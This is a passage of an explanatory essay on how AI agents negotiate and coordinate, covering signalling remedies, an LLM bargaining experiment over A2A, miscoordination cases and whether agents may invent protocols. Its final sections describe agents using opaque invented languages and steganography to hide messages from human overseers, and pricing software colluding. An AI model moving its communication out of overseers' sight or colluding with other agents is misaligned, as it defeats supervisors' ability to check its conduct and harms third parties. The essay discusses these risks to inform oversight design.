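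A counterpart can also pretend not to understand. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one announces that she won't swerve, the other may pretend to be deaf or confused. An agent should therefore test comprehension in a case where misunderstanding would hurt the counterpart.

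| Problem | Remedy | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't understand you" | Shared examples | List 50 past deliveries and the urgency it would give each |
| "I have no reason to believe you" | Verification | Forward the customer's signed deadline |
| "I have no reason to believe you" | Reputation | Let the delivery agent keep a record of its false alarms |
| "I have no reason to believe you" | Costly signal | Pay a surcharge that only an urgent delivery would justify |

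*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and verifiable claims, which an agent can withhold but not falsify, at the other. When claims are verifiable, silence can also be informative. A shop with a tight deadline would prove it, so the delivery agent can assume that a shop that offers no proof isn't in a hurry. If the agent has a sensor that no counterpart can fool, it can judge the result without relying on anything the counterpart says.

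Reputation works only if the agents expect to meet again. Suppose a lie gains the shop 1 today but loses it 0.2 on every later delivery. If there are more than five later deliveries, the shop loses more than it gains. A shop that can return under a new name loses nothing, so the delivery agent has to be able to recognize it.

A costly signal can work at the first meeting. If a late delivery would cost an urgent shop €50 and any other shop €10, only the urgent shop will pay a €30 surcharge for priority.

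When cooperation depends on a promise rather than a fact, the agents need a way to make the promise binding. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each partner could leave a deposit of 2 with a third party and forfeit it by slacking. Working hard would then yield more than slacking whatever the other partner did (7 rather than 6, or 5 rather than 4), so both would work hard. An escrow service could similarly help the print shop and the customer who each wait for the other to go first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that software could make more sophisticated promises enforceable, including ones that depend on what the other party does.

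All these remedies presuppose some understanding. A surcharge proves nothing to an agent that takes it for a tip.

### Language models bargaining in A2A's format

A2A can carry an offer from one company's agent to another's but doesn't check whether the resulting deal is good. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) presents message formats for bargaining and auctions that fit inside A2A's tasks, and a program that checks each message against the rules before it reaches the other agent.

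In their bargaining test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each took all of the good it valued more, their joint gain would be 400, the maximum. An even split would give them 300, or 75% of that. Each agent had instructions to keep its values private, so the pair had to discover from the offers that a better trade existed.

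| Model on both sides | Messages | Pairs that agreed | Average share of the maximum, if they agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 76% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 78% | 8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76% | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 84% | 7 points |
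| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 83% | 6 points |

The smaller model, Llama 3.1, barely did better than an even split in any condition. Llama 4 Scout achieved more of the available gain with the fixed format, but checking its messages did not improve the average. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasize that checking made results more consistent. This effect is clear for the smaller model, but with 30 trials per condition, the difference for Llama 4 Scout could easily be due to chance.

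The fixed format's advantage in reaching agreement is also smaller than it looks. The researchers read the smaller model's three conversations that were scored as failures and found that two had ended in agreement. The scoring program had missed these agreements because the agents hadn't written "ACCEPT" in the expected way. In the third, an agent had accepted its own counterproposal.

They also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders in such an auction can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. The three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the one who valued it at 90 always won. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 did so once, and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Its inaccurate bids did no harm here, but a bid of 75 would lose to a rival that bid 80. A company that checked only who won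 would not have noticed the difference between the models.

In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. Both models are far weaker than today's best, and each negotiated only with copies of itself. The results therefore don't show how agents from different companies would bargain.

### Where coordination fails

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "miscoordination" for failures among agents with the same goals and "conflict" for failures among agents whose goals partly differ. It predicts that miscoordination will tend to decline as AI systems get better at communicating, but that greater capability could make conflict worse. For example, an assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Every restaurant's system would understand the booking, but most of the restaurants would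 be left with an empty table.

Agents with the same aim can often coordinate by having one announce its plan and the others follow. This fails if they have no time to talk, if talking uses too many resources, or if they don't realize they need to coordinate. Even when they talk, they may connect the same words to different actions because they use different tools.

In an experiment described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Together, the two blocked the emergency vehicle's path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two for copies without this training. Each trained model was following a sensible rule, and agents have little time to discuss which rule to use when an ambulance is approaching. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but a newer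 model trained to follow one country's rules could face the same mismatch.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also includes two case studies from real markets where many companies' software interacts. It attributes the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, to network effects and destabilizing feedback. It classes German petrol stations' use of pricing algorithms as collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation at someone else's expense. The harm in the petrol market came from software coordinating too well, and neither case involved agents misreading each other's messages.

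### Protocols that people can't read

Companies therefore have to decide how freely their agents may invent protocols. One argument for allowing it is efficiency, since protocols that agents negotiated with Agora cost far less to use than English. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that links between servers in a data centre can carry far more information than human language. Agents can also invent protocols for requests that no standard covers and for machines that can't process English. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that agents may even need to invent protocols where safety is critical, because language models talking freely don't always identify what they have to coordinate.

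The main argument against this is that human overseers may not be able to follow the conversation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* predicts that people often won't be able to immediately read what machines share with each other. Languages that agents develop in training usually lack features of human language, such as phrases whose meaning follows from their parts. If two pricing agents used such a language, a supervisor reading the log couldn't tell whether they were exchanging stock levels or agreeing to raise prices.

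Requiring English would not fully solve this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also lists a case of language models using steganography, hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. Nobody will read thousands of routine messages a day, so software will do most of the checking. In Albayaydh and Zhao's experiment, software misread some agreements in free English, while the fixed format avoided this problem. But the fixed format could enforce only rules that someone had written down, and a manipulative argument inside a valid message would have passed.

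A compact code with a published definition may therefore be easier to supervise than English. Agora's protocol documents are a good model, because people can read them and every message identifies the document it follows. A code that exists only inside two neural networks is much harder to supervise.

Companies could let agents compress routine data however they like, as long as the agents publish their definitions. They could also require standard, readable terms for offers, payments and anything that can't be undone. Overseers could then decode a sample of messages and compare them with what the receiving agent did. If A means frozen goods in the published code, but the warehouse agent keeps opening the dry bay when it receives A, either it has misunderstood the code or the two agents are using A to mean something else.
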